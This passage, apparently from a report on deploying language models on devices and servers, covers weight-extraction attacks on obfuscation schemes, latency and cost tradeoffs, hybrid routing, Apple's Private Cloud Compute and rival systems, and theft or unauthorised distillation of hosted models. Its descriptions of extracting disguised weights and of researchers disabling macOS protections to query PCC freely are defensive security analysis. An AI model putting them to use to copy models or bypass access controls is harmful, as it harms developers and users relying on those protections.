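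Obfuscation needs less protected memory, but the study by Zhou and colleagues, published in September 2026, gives a developer little reason to rely on the existing schemes. They assumed an attacker who knows the public model the developer started from, records the disguised weights as they pass to the graphics processor, and has at most 1 percent as much labelled data as the developer used for training. The attacker aligns several differently disguised versions of the same weights, works out what the disguises have in common and subtracts it, then uses the small dataset to repair the remaining errors.

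The experiments covered four models on tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment or recognising an object in a picture. Copies made this way averaged about 90 percent accuracy, whichever of the earlier schemes disguised the original. An attacker with the unprotected weights and the same data reached 91 percent, and one with only the public model and the data reached 63 percent. The developer's private training therefore added about 28 percentage points of accuracy, and the schemes kept about one of those points from the attacker.

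Zhou and colleagues' own scheme brought the average down to 62 percent, so the disguised weights gave the attacker no measurable help. But they tested it only against this attack, and AACS showed that a scheme that resists the last attack may still be broken by the next. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its task was sorting sentences into categories, which is easier to copy than writing good answers. The attack needs a public starting point, which Gemini Nano 4's published base model would provide.

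Obfuscation is also still slow. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one protected block of a small language model took about 0.9 seconds to process a long input, and the graphics processor accounted for only about 5 milliseconds of that. The rest went to moving data in and out of the protected area, and to disguising and restoring it. A commercial product would surely be much faster, because the prototype was written in Python and passed data between two processes. But if both options are available, the evidence for keeping the whole model in protected hardware is stronger than the evidence for disguising it.

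### What a delay is worth

Suppose that being the only company with a model is worth $1 million a month for twelve months, and that an extraction ends this advantage completely. If somebody extracts an unprotected model after a week, the developer collects about $0.25 million. If protection holds for four months, the developer collects $4 million. The delay is worth about $3.75 million before subtracting the cost of the protection.

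The monthly figure should include only the income that a leak would take away. It is easy to overestimate because a product may keep most of its income after a leak. Volckmann found that even a crack in the first week cost a game publisher only about a fifth of its revenue. If a leak did similar damage to an AI product, exclusivity would be worth $1 million a month only if the product earned $5 million a month. Extracted models have so far attracted few users, which suggests a smaller loss, at least where similar models are free to download.

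The timing of the income moves the estimate the other way. If monthly income starts at $2 million and falls steadily to nothing over the year, the total is still $12 million, but the same delay saves about $6.2 million. Protection is worth more early than late for any product that ages quickly, which is why game publishers care so much about the first weeks.

A developer also doesn't know when the model would be extracted, with or without protection. If protection has a 50 percent chance of holding until month four and otherwise fails in the first week, the expected saving in the original example falls to about $1.9 million. If nobody would have extracted the unprotected model until month three, even protection that holds until month four saves only about $1 million. The AACS formula helps a developer who can estimate the average time to extraction but not the date. It holds exactly for a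 single product if the chance of extraction stays constant over time and the value decays exponentially. With a time constant of six months, raising the average time to extraction from a week to four months raises the share of the value kept from 4 to 40 percent, a gain of about $4.3 million on a $12 million model.

A developer deciding how much protection to buy should count the inconvenience to users as well as engineering and licence fees. Every user of a protected model waits a little longer for each answer, including the great majority who would never have tried to copy it. The CITP researchers could not play their own HD-DVDs on their computers because the protection rejected the video cards, and they pointed out that copy protection can reduce sales by more than it saves. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* attributes Denuvo's bad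 reputation to its effect on games' performance. Before launch, a developer can give some test users the protected version and measure whether they use it less than others use the unprotected one.

Protection only postpones the release of the weights, so the same arithmetic does not work for safety. How much the delay helps depends on what happens during it. If other developers will publish equally capable models after a year, a leaked model adds to the danger only until then, and delaying the leak by four months would remove about a third of that period. If an extracted copy would help people get past a filter, three or four months may be enough to build a new filter and send it to most devices.

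The developer has to start that work while the protection still holds, and should decide before launch who will do it. If nobody does the work in that time, people who want to misuse the model will face the same defences in month four as they would have in week one.

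## Working out which tasks need a local model

Nobody can extract a model that was never on the device, so it makes sense to ask which features need a local model before paying to protect one. Developers usually give four reasons for running a model locally: faster responses, working without a network, lower server bills, and keeping data on the device. These reasons are decisive for some features, but for many others a local model is only convenient, and the developer could move the feature to a server if a copied model would do too much damage.

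*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, predicts that small local models will summarise, autocomplete and rewrite text while harder requests go to data centres. This fairly describes current products, but it doesn't establish which of those tasks need a local model. Autocomplete probably does, but most summaries would work just as well from a server.

### Response time

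A request to a hosted model has to travel to a data centre and back, which takes too long for some features however fast the model is. A suggestion for the next word is useless once the user has typed it. Live captions and dictation have the same problem when the connection is slow. People expect to wait a little for a document summary, so a local model isn't necessary there. It may help, but it can easily be slower than a hosted one.

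A phone answers a request in two steps. It reads the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. Apple, describing tests on its laptops, explains that the chip's calculating speed limits the first step, while memory bandwidth limits the second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read data from memory. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the chip has to read the entire model again each time. This sets a ceiling on speed:

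tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists a memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second for the iPhone 16 Pro. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model with 2-bit weights (0.75 gigabytes) can generate at most 80 tokens a second. A dense 20-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights (10 gigabytes) can generate at most 6, and it would barely fit on a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory. A desktop Mac with an M4 Max chip has about nine times the bandwidth, so it could run the larger model at up to about 55 tokens a second.

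Real phones fall well short of the ceiling. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights in *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026). Its weights also take up about 0.75 gigabytes before overheads. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the model generated the same 819-token essay twenty times with a one-second pause between runs. Its speed peaked at 40 tokens a second and fell to about 24 as the phone heated up. On a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, it settled at about 10 tokens a second. They tested only one phone of each kind, with different software on each, so the gap between the two is weak evidence about the chips.

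Even 10 tokens a second is faster than most people read. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people read 4.8 tokens a second on average and listened to 3.3. Slow generation matters more when the user needs the finished text before using it, since a 500-token email takes 50 seconds at 10 tokens a second. It also matters when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the user has to wait while it generates tokens they won't read.

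Long prompts can eliminate a local model's speed advantage. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, ran a 0.8-billion-parameter model on a POCO F6, an Android phone, and found that it took about 18 seconds to produce its first word when given a 1,200-token prompt. A long email thread could easily be that length. The iPhone in the other test read its prompt roughly ten times as fast, so the delay depends heavily on the phone and its software. For comparison, *As We May Search* (2026), a study of answering questions from documents, recorded 0.9 seconds for a small hosted model reading five passages.

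A developer can also hide the network delay without shipping a capable model. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes models of 8 to 30 million parameters that write the first four to eight words of an answer on the device while a hosted model prepares the rest. The user is already reading when the hosted model takes over. Fewer than about one in twelve answers needed the hosted model to recover from a bad opening. The largest of these models is a hundredth the size of Apple's 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core, and someone who extracted its weights would get a model built to write only the first few words of an answer.

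### Working offline and keeping data on the device

A feature needs a local model for offline use if people want it where they have no signal and the rest of the feature works there too. Translating a sign abroad and dictating a note on a plane both qualify, but booking a hotel doesn't, because the booking itself needs a connection. Many other requests, such as summarizing yesterday's messages, can wait for a connection. A developer can count how often people try to use a feature offline before deciding whether it has to work offline. If they rarely do, a much smaller fallback model may be good enough for those occasions.

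Privacy is a stronger reason to run a model locally when the developer has promised, or the law requires, that the data stay on the device. The clearest example so far is the Android service that checks pictures for nudity, since few people would accept sending every private picture to Google. Privacy is a weaker reason when the developer already holds the data. For example, summarising a customer's email on their phone protects very little if the company already stores that email on its servers.

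Running a feature locally doesn't guarantee privacy. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of small models that extract information from text, notes that logs, poor disk security and usage reports can still expose what people enter. A developer that trusts a server system built to keep no user data, such as Private Cloud Compute, will also have fewer features that must run locally for privacy.

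### Server cost

Suppose an app has 100 million users who each make 20 requests a day, and each request uses 500 tokens, including the prompt. That is a trillion tokens a day. At an illustrative $0.10 per million tokens, the developer would pay $100,000 a day for a hosted model, or $36.5 million a year.

The annual cost is about 37 cents per user, so it isn't a decisive argument for local models. A company that sells phones for hundreds of dollars can absorb that, and so can most subscription services. A free app that earns a dollar a year from each user would have more trouble.

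The price depends heavily on the model and on the mix of tokens read and written. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give prices from August 2025, when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cost $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.14 per million written. If each request had a 400-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the daily bill would be $52,000. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, at $0.22 and $0.88, it would be $352,000. No phone could run Qwen3-235B, so the saving from a local model should be measured against the price of hosting a model of about the quality a phone could manage.

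Local models cost money too. Sending a 0.75-gigabyte file to 100 million users means transferring 75 million gigabytes. At an illustrative one cent per gigabyte, each complete release would cost $750,000, or about a week of hosting at the earlier example's $100,000 a day. The developer also has to pay engineers to make the model work on many kinds of device. With only 100,000 users, hosting would cost $100 a day, and switching to a local model wouldn't save enough to pay even one engineer.

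How often a feature runs matters more than the exact price. If an app used the model 2,000 times a day for each user, perhaps to monitor their typing, the same calculation would give $10 million a day, or $36.50 per user per year. Few free products could pay for that. Cost can therefore make a local model necessary for features that run constantly in the background. For a feature that people open a few times a day, the savings are usually just one benefit to weigh alongside the others.

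Some of the saving also comes from shifting costs to the user, who supplies the chip and the electricity. A data centre can process many people's requests together, reading each weight once for the whole batch, but a phone normally serves only one person and can't do this. On one type of data-centre chip, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that processing requests in batches of 64 produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as processing them one at a time.

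### Memory, battery and the variety of devices

An app can use much less memory than a phone's advertised total. According to Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on mobile models, the system may shut down an app that uses more than about 2 gigabytes on an 8-gigabyte phone. Shekar and colleagues found at most 2.9 gigabytes free on their 8-gigabyte phone with other apps open. Their software did not load a model that needed 2.5 gigabytes because it also kept 0.45 gigabytes in reserve. They are cautious because an 8-gigabyte Samsung phone never worked again after they ran a 7-billion-parameter model on it in an early experiment.

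Developers can't count on newer phones having more memory. Separate Concerns points out that memory has become expensive and that the Pixel 11 Pro has less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro. Within a fixed memory limit, it is generally better to have more parameters and store each one less precisely. In tests by Shekar and colleagues, a model with 1.7 billion parameters at 3 bits predicted text better than one with 360 million at 16 bits, although the two files were similar in size.

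The battery is a smaller problem for occasional use. Writing the twenty long essays used 5 percent of the iPhone's charge, so even if the phone wrote all 500 tokens of each request in the cost example, a day's requests would use about 3 percent. For a writing feature on another phone, Zou and colleagues found that local processing drew at least 38 percent more power than sending the text to a server. They also found that running the memory and the AI chip more slowly could cut the power those parts used by 44 percent, with the model still writing more than 10 tokens a second.

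Download size rules out large models for many apps. Apple and Google can install a model with the operating system or in the background, but an app developer has to persuade each user to download it. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article on Apple's 2026 models, describes downloading and running models with several billion parameters as impractical for most apps, and predicts that iPhone developers will use the models that come with the device instead. This also spares them the extraction problem, because an app that calls Apple's model contains no weights of its own, or at most a small add-on.

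A developer that ships its own model has to support very different hardware. After installation, phone software often has to translate the model into instructions for the particular chip, which Separate Concerns says can take over a minute on Apple's AI processor. Speed also depends on settings. In the tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the iPhone read a 258-token prompt in half a second and the Samsung took 91 seconds, largely because the researchers had chosen settings that kept the Samsung cool. Phones that can't run the model will still need a hosted version, so the developer has two versions to maintain. If half of an app's users have such phones, the local model saves at most half of the server bill.

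### How Apple fits 20 billion parameters on a phone

In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, but it uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Otherwise it would probably be far too slow and too large for a phone.

Many large models already work in a similar way. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of separate groups of weights called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces the number of weights the chip has to read, but not the memory the model takes up. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready in working memory. A phone has much more flash storage, where it keeps photos and apps, than working memory, but reading from flash is far slower.

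For illustration, if flash storage supplied 2 gigabytes per second and each token needed a new gigabyte of experts, loading them would take half a second per token. Loading one gigabyte for the whole answer would add half a second in total. Core Advanced mostly follows the second approach. According to Apple, the full model stays in flash storage, and a small part of the network processes the prompt and selects a set of experts. The phone copies these into working memory and combines them with shared weights that are always active. The result behaves like a dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The model also reselects its experts from time to time while generating the answer.

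Apple's researchers had been working towards this for some time. *LLM in a flash* (2023) ran models up to twice the size of the available memory by loading weights from flash storage as needed and reusing recently active ones. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, then trained the main model together with a small predictor that uses the instruction to pick the parameters most relevant to the task.

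Apple's announcement doesn't give the number of bits per weight, but at 2 bits, 4 billion active parameters would take up 1 gigabyte. By the speed formula, the model could then produce up to 60 tokens a second at the bandwidth used above, or up to 240 at the 1-billion setting. It still needs a lot of memory. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes it running on phones with 12 gigabytes, and many devices that support Apple's other AI features will get only the smaller Core.

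Extraction puts all 20 billion parameters at risk, because the whole model is in the phone's storage, including experts that a particular owner may never use. If Apple encrypts the stored file well, an attacker who reads the working memory during one request would get only the active weights and would have to collect the others over many different requests. That would be tedious, but the attacker could automate it. An attacker who decrypts the file gets everything at once and can run it on a computer with far more memory than a phone. A developer that copies Apple's design should therefore assess what a leak of the full model would give away, even if no user ever runs more than a fifth of it at a time.

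It is less clear that the features needed such a large model. There is a good case for running dictation and spoken voices locally, and Core Advanced handles both at its 1-billion-parameter setting. In Apple's tests, people preferred the new dictation 44.7 percent of the time and the old 17.6 percent. They rated the new voices 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for the old ones. These are substantial improvements, but Apple compared the model only with its previous systems. A separate 1-billion-parameter model trained for speech might have achieved much of the same gain and left far less on the phone to copy.

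### How much demand small models can meet

In *Intelligence per Watt*, the largest study of this question, Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave about a million single questions to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters at a time. Half of the questions were real messages to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and about 38,500 came from two harder multiple-choice tests. For the chat messages, another AI model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, and a win or a tie counted as success. The researchers checked the other answers against known solutions.

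Their headline result is that local models could handle 88.7 percent of the questions. This counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, so it assumes that a user has them all installed and always knows which one to ask. Having so many attempts inflates the score. One of the multiple-choice tests offers ten options per question. If 20 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.9^20 of the questions, or about 88 percent. The real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is surely smaller. But the 88.7 percent figure is a poor guide to what one model on one device can do.

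The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on about 71 percent. It uses few of its weights for each token but has 120 billion in total, and it ran on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-4B, which is closer to what a phone can hold, averaged about 50 percent. On an iPhone 16 Pro, with 4-bit weights and a smaller selection of questions, it scored 38 percent and took 37 seconds per question. On the Mac, the same model scored 44.5 percent and took 3.5 seconds.

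| Setup in *Intelligence per Watt* | Questions handled |
|---|---|
| Best of more than 20 models, chosen afterwards for each question | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, on a Mac with 128 GB of memory | about 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, average over the four sets of questions | about 50% |
| Qwen3-4B at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro, smaller set of questions | 38% |

The type of request matters as much as the model. The best local model did as well as Qwen3-235B or better on 89 percent of the chat messages, many of which asked for help with creative writing, but solved only about 65 percent of the reasoning problems. Tasks with many steps were much harder. On GAIA, which tests how well a model uses tools to complete an assistant's tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model running on the Mac succeeded 6.4 percent of the time. Hosted models have also improved greatly since the study, so matching Qwen3-235B no longer suggests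 that users would be as happy with a local model as with a current hosted one.

Local models are improving quickly. The share of questions that the best single local model could handle rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2025, although the hardware in the comparison also became more powerful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that a model running on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for the tests. A phone has far less memory bandwidth than such a card, so models that run on phones should lag further behind.

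More recent studies mostly cover narrower tasks, where small models can do very well. In *As We May Search*, the best small model that ran on a laptop gave answers containing the correct text for 56 percent of questions about supplied documents, compared with 60 percent for the hosted gpt-4o-mini. The difference is about six of the 147 scored questions, though gpt-4o-mini was already an old model by then. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* found that models with fewer than a billion parameters could rival leading hosted models at identifying relationships between people, places and other things in a text. Only the small models had been trained for this task, so the result is encouraging for anyone with one well-defined task and enough training examples.

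A simple task can still go wrong on a small model. *Less Is More* (2026) describes adding one to a mobile word game to write hints. The app needed each answer in a fixed format that its code could read. A large hosted model will almost always follow the format, but small ones may translate the labels into another language, stop halfway, or put the wrong content in the correct format. Handling these failures took a lot of extra engineering. For a game with a fixed list of words, a developer could avoid most of this work by having a large model write the hints in advance and shipping them as ordinary text.

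A developer can't work out from these percentages how many of its own users' requests a small model will satisfy. It has to collect typical requests and test the exact file it means to ship. It can do much of this testing on a server. Shekar and colleagues ran one model file on a phone and on a server, and the two runs were either both right or both wrong on 171 of 180 questions. The drop from 44.5 to 38 percent on the iPhone is a good reason to repeat the final test on real devices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute that drop to a different quantization method and the phone's limited memory.

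### What a feature would lose on a server

For each feature, the developer can ask what users would lose if it ran on a server. The answer should be something they would notice, such as captions that lag behind the speaker. "Better privacy" is too vague unless the developer can say which data would leave the device and who would then be able to see it. These are plausible answers for some common features:

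| Feature | What users lose if it is hosted | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word suggestions | Suggestions arrive too late | Very small local model |
| Dictation | Offline use, and live text on a slow connection | Local speech model |
| Blurring explicit pictures | Private pictures leave the phone | Small local classifier |
| Summarising stored email | Offline summaries | Hosted model |
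| Generating images | Offline use, and some privacy | Hosted model |
| Planning and booking a trip | Very little, since booking needs a network | Hosted model |

Apple divides tasks in a similar way, even though it makes its own phones and chips and has strong reasons to run as much as it can on them. It uses servers for image generation, complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools.

If users would lose nothing they care about with a hosted model, the only reason to use a local one is to save on server costs, which the developer can compare directly with the damage an extracted copy might do. The developer can settle doubtful cases by giving a hosted version to some users, including people with poor connections, and seeing whether they use the feature less.

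Developers should ask separately for each feature whether it needs a local model, because one local model often serves several features. Dictation might need a model with 1 billion parameters, while summaries would be slightly better with 4 billion. If the developer ships the larger model for both, it has exposed an extra 3 billion parameters for a feature that could have run on a server.

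## Keeping the strongest model on servers

Many developers will find that some features need a local model and others work better on a server. The usual solution is a hybrid design, in which a small model on the device handles the requests it can and software called a router sends the rest to a larger hosted model.

Apple has published more about its hybrid design than its competitors have about theirs. Its devices store AFM 3 Core or Core Advanced, and its larger models run on Private Cloud Compute (PCC).

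### How the router decides

The simplest kind of router follows a fixed rule for each feature. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and found a background program that chooses between the local model and Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting ran locally, while summarising a text or turning it into a table went to PCC. The Mail app wrote its short inbox previews locally but used PCC for full summaries and suggested replies. The system did not show users where a request was going, and it had no setting to use only local models.

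Fixed rules are predictable, but they send easy summaries to the server and keep difficult rewrites on the phone. A router can instead judge each request, for example by letting the local model try first and checking its answer. This wastes time whenever the local model fails. If a local attempt takes *a* seconds, a hosted answer takes *b* seconds, and the local model succeeds on a fraction *f* of requests, the average wait is

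a + (1 − f) × b

Trying the local model first reduces the average wait only if its success rate, *f*, is greater than *a/b*, where *a* is the time for a local attempt and *b* is the time for a hosted answer. If a local attempt takes two seconds and a hosted answer takes three, the local model has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. The formula assumes that the router catches every bad answer. Small models can give fluent but wrong answers, so a developer should measure how many the router misses before relying on this method.

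A router on the device can't restrict what people ask the hosted model, because the device's owner can change or bypass the router. When Dittmar and colleagues studied Apple's PCC, Apple offered no general chat interface to it. They switched off two of macOS's security protections and wrote their own interface, which sent PCC whatever prompts they chose. A developer that wants to block certain requests to its hosted model has to check them on the server.

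### What app developers choose, and what happens at the limit

In June 2026 Apple opened a PCC model to other companies' apps. An app that already uses the on-device model can switch by changing one line of code, so the developer of the app does the routing. In a video for these developers, Apple (2026) compares the two models:

| | On-device model | PCC model |
|---|---|---|
| Works offline | Yes | No |
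| Request limit | None | Daily limit for each user |
| Text it can handle at once | 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices | 32,768 tokens |
| Reasoning before it answers | No | Three levels |

Apple advises developers to test both the on-device model and the server model on their own feature, since the on-device model may do better than they expect. Apple does not charge developers for tokens on the server model, but it offers the model only to apps with fewer than 2 million downloads. A more popular app needs another host for its large model.

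Apple counts requests against a daily limit on the user's iCloud account. Once the user reaches the limit, further requests fail with an error that the app has to handle. Apple's example app disables the button and shows the user how to get a higher limit, such as by paying for iCloud+.

An app could also fall back on the local model, which is the only way to give an immediate answer offline, but this won't work for every request. A 20,000-token report fits within the PCC model's limit, but a local model with an 8,192-token limit would have to read it in at least three parts, and probably more because the answer also counts towards the limit. The developer should test these fallback answers separately, since users will see them on the days when they use the feature most.

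### Following a request through Private Cloud Compute

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a medical letter, and the router sends the request to a server. Some methods can run a model on encrypted data, so the letter could stay encrypted throughout, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI servers, cites one that generates only about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-token summary would take more than eight minutes. The server therefore has to decrypt the letter, and Apple designed PCC to keep others from reading it and to delete it from the server afterwards.

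Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which first described the system in 2024, and the study by Dittmar and colleagues explain how this works. Before making any requests, the phone proves to an Apple identity service that it is allowed to use Private Cloud Compute and receives a long-lived credential. It exchanges the credential for a batch of one-time passes and attaches one to each request.

Apple needs to know that a pass is genuine without knowing whose it is. It does this with blind signatures. In a simplified version, the phone chooses a random number r and multiplies the pass m by r^e, where e is part of Apple's public key. Apple signs the result by raising it to a secret power d. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a public number N, and Apple chose e and d so that raising r to both powers gives r again:

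(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r (mod N)

The phone divides by r to get m^d, which is Apple's signature on a pass that Apple has never seen. Anyone can check the signature later, but Apple can't match the pass to the phone that requested it.

The phone then requests servers and receives a short list. Each server provides an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware about the software the server is running. The statement contains measurements, short numbers calculated from the software that change if any part of it changes. The phone compares them with a public log of approved releases. Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove one without detection. If a server's measurements don't match a release in the log, or Apple hasn't certified its hardware, the phone won't send it anything.

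If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers on its list can read it. The equipment that distributes requests around the data centre can't read them and has no information about who sent them, so it can't steer one person's requests to a compromised server. If there were 1,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for ten of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1 percent of requests, but couldn't choose whose.

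The encrypted request travels through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and it doesn't pass the address on to the PCC server. The server still reads the whole letter, including the patient's name if the letter contains it.

The server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Apple left out the tools that engineers normally use to log in to a server and inspect it, and it allows only predefined types of log to leave the machine. Each server encrypts its data storage with random keys that it doesn't keep after a restart, so anything written there by mistake then becomes unreadable.

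Apple seems to have relaxed its rule against keeping anything between requests, at least for conversations. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a new contents list for Apple's PCC security guide that includes an agent working over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state". A conversation is hard to run without some memory of its earlier turns. A user's data can presumably now stay on a server for longer than a single answer takes, though the server may still delete everything when the conversation ends.

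### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the compiled software for every PCC release, the log, and the source code for some security-critical components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run a slightly modified PCC server on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious kind of remote attack and up to $250,000 for accessing users' request data outside the protected servers.

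These arrangements let researchers catch Apple breaking its promises, though sometimes too late to prevent harm. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so phones may trust a version that no outsider has examined. The log would still preserve evidence of what the servers ran.

Apple's builds are also not reproducible, so outsiders can't compile the published source code and get exactly the software Apple runs. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, treats this as a major gap. The lack of reproducible builds does slow inspection, because researchers have to work from compiled code. But they can still find out what PCC runs without the source code, since the attestation and the log tie each server to compiled software they can download.

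Dittmar and colleagues tested the real service between December 2025 and early March 2026. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol, and found no sign that earlier requests affected later answers. They also found that Apple handled the passes less strictly than it had claimed:

- They could use a one-time pass between two and five times.
- The service accepted a credential from one device with passes from another, although Apple's documentation described a check that they belonged together.
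- The servers did not verify the signature on the long-lived credential, although the published source code contained that check.

None of this allowed the researchers to read anyone's requests. The missing signature check is still a bad sign for a system that outsiders should be able to verify, because anyone who read only the source code would have believed the check was active. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

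Even with all this material, a PCC user has to assume that Apple's chips report their software accurately, that the company running the relay doesn't share internet addresses with Apple, and that the phone, whose software Apple also writes, carries out the checks properly. A flaw in the published software could expose data even if everyone involved is honest.

### The move to Google Cloud

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. AFM 3 Cloud, the main server model for text, still runs on Apple silicon. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the most demanding reasoning and tasks that require several tools, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud.

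Apple reports that its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of text prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7 percent. It also reports that Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction by roughly another 10 percent for text and 14 percent for understanding images. These are averages over general prompts, and Apple gives no comparable figure for tasks that use several tools, where the bigger model should help most. If the gain on those tasks is no larger, it is a modest benefit to weigh against having to trust three more companies.

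According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the requirements for the new servers are the same as before:

1. They keep no user data after a request.
2. Technical measures enforce the guarantees.
3. Staff have no special access to running servers.
4. Attackers cannot target a particular user.
5. Researchers can verify all of this.

Apple also keeps control of the software, since its devices will trust only Private Cloud Compute (PCC) software that Apple has cryptographically approved. It promises to publish the compiled software too.

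The change is in the hardware. In its own data centres, Apple designs the chips, inspects the components of each server before sealing it, and runs the building. In Google Cloud, Google has physical control of the servers. Users also rely on Intel's processors to isolate PCC from the rest of the machine, on NVIDIA's chips to protect the data while the model runs, and on Google's Titan chip to check that the machine has started correctly. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the project, which included working with Apple on open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect that layer too.

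Apple has tried to avoid depending on any one of these companies. For components that could leak user data if compromised, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so an attacker who could forge one vendor's attestations would still have to get past the other's. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware that it can add to but not rewrite undetected, to make it harder for someone to introduce a tampered machine. It verifies the host machine's software rather than relying on the isolation hardware to stop every attack from outside the protected area.

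These precautions are sensible, but there is less evidence about how well they work than for the older servers. Apple wrote in June that the Google Cloud system would get its full protections gradually, during a summer preview. The tests by Dittmar and colleagues ended before then and covered only the older system. A developer considering a similar arrangement should find out which protections are active when it starts sending user data, because a security guide may describe the finished design.

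### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's TPU chips. Like PCC, it has a relay that hides users' internet addresses and a log for checking software. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed selected parts of the system, including the source code of the server that receives requests and the settings meant to keep private data out of crash reports. Google called the outside review of its design a "foundational step" and planned to add more ways for others to verify the system. *OpenPcc* describes the system's assurances as difficult to verify. A good audit can go deeper than a volunteer working from compiled code, but it covers only the version the auditors saw, so users have to trust that later versions are as good.

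Meta's Private Processing lets people use its AI on their WhatsApp messages. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's promise that "not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read the messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system in 2025. According to flyingpenguin, the audit found eight high-severity problems, each of which let a server pass attestation even though the measurement was incomplete. For example, if a measurement covers a program but not a settings file that the program loads, someone can change the file and the server will still look genuine.

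flyingpenguin uses these findings as an argument against Apple's new servers, which rely on similar hardware. But the auditors attributed the problems to the way Meta had built and deployed its system, and Apple may have avoided them. The audit does show that an attestation can be perfectly valid and still miss the part of the system that matters.

### Protecting the weights is a separate job

Apple, Google and Meta designed these systems to hide users' data from the company that runs the servers. People often call them "secure" without saying what they protect, so readers may assume that this includes the model. The weights on PCC are safer than those on a phone mainly because they stay in a data centre and users receive only the answers.

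Apple does not appear to include the weights of the models that serve its users in the software it publishes for inspection. It lists the operating system, the applications and "all relevant executables", but not the weights. Its research tools let people run what Apple calls "demonstration models". Dittmar and colleagues describe the production models as not openly accessible, and had to query the service thousands of times to measure its model's accuracy. Publishing the weights would add little to the privacy checks, because other software on the server controls where users' data goes and when it is deleted.

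A developer can use the same kind of hardware to protect weights, but has to arrange this separately. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the server. The machine gets the decryption keys only if its measurements match an approved version. Changing a driver or the program that runs the model changes the measurements, so the machine can't get the keys for the production model until the developer approves the new version.

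Anthropic describes a similar design, in which a key server releases the keys only to a machine that has proved it is isolated, runs reviewed code and has its debugging features switched off. Anthropic still relies on the companies that supply its computers for the physical security of the data centre and for the software that divides each computer into virtual machines.

The two kinds of protection guard against different people. A PCC user doesn't want Apple to see a medical letter, while a developer who encrypts its weights doesn't want the cloud company, or an intruder in its data centre, to copy the model. The LessWrong post argues that one protected system can do both, which seems right, and that AI companies will want to build such systems partly for that reason. Apple needs to protect its weights more now that one of its best models runs in another company's data centre. When it announced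 the move, Apple described how it would protect users' data there but didn't describe any specific protection for the weights. Google helped build the model, so Apple may worry less about Google seeing it than about someone stealing it.

### Theft and copying that hosting does not prevent

A thief can still take hosted weights by breaking into the data centre's systems, recruiting someone with access, or finding a flaw in the software that handles the decrypted weights. The loss would be greater than if someone extracted a model from a phone, because the developer keeps the models it most wants to protect on servers.

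People can also copy much of what a hosted model does without stealing anything from the data centre. They distil it without the developer's permission, using answers collected through the ordinary customer interface.

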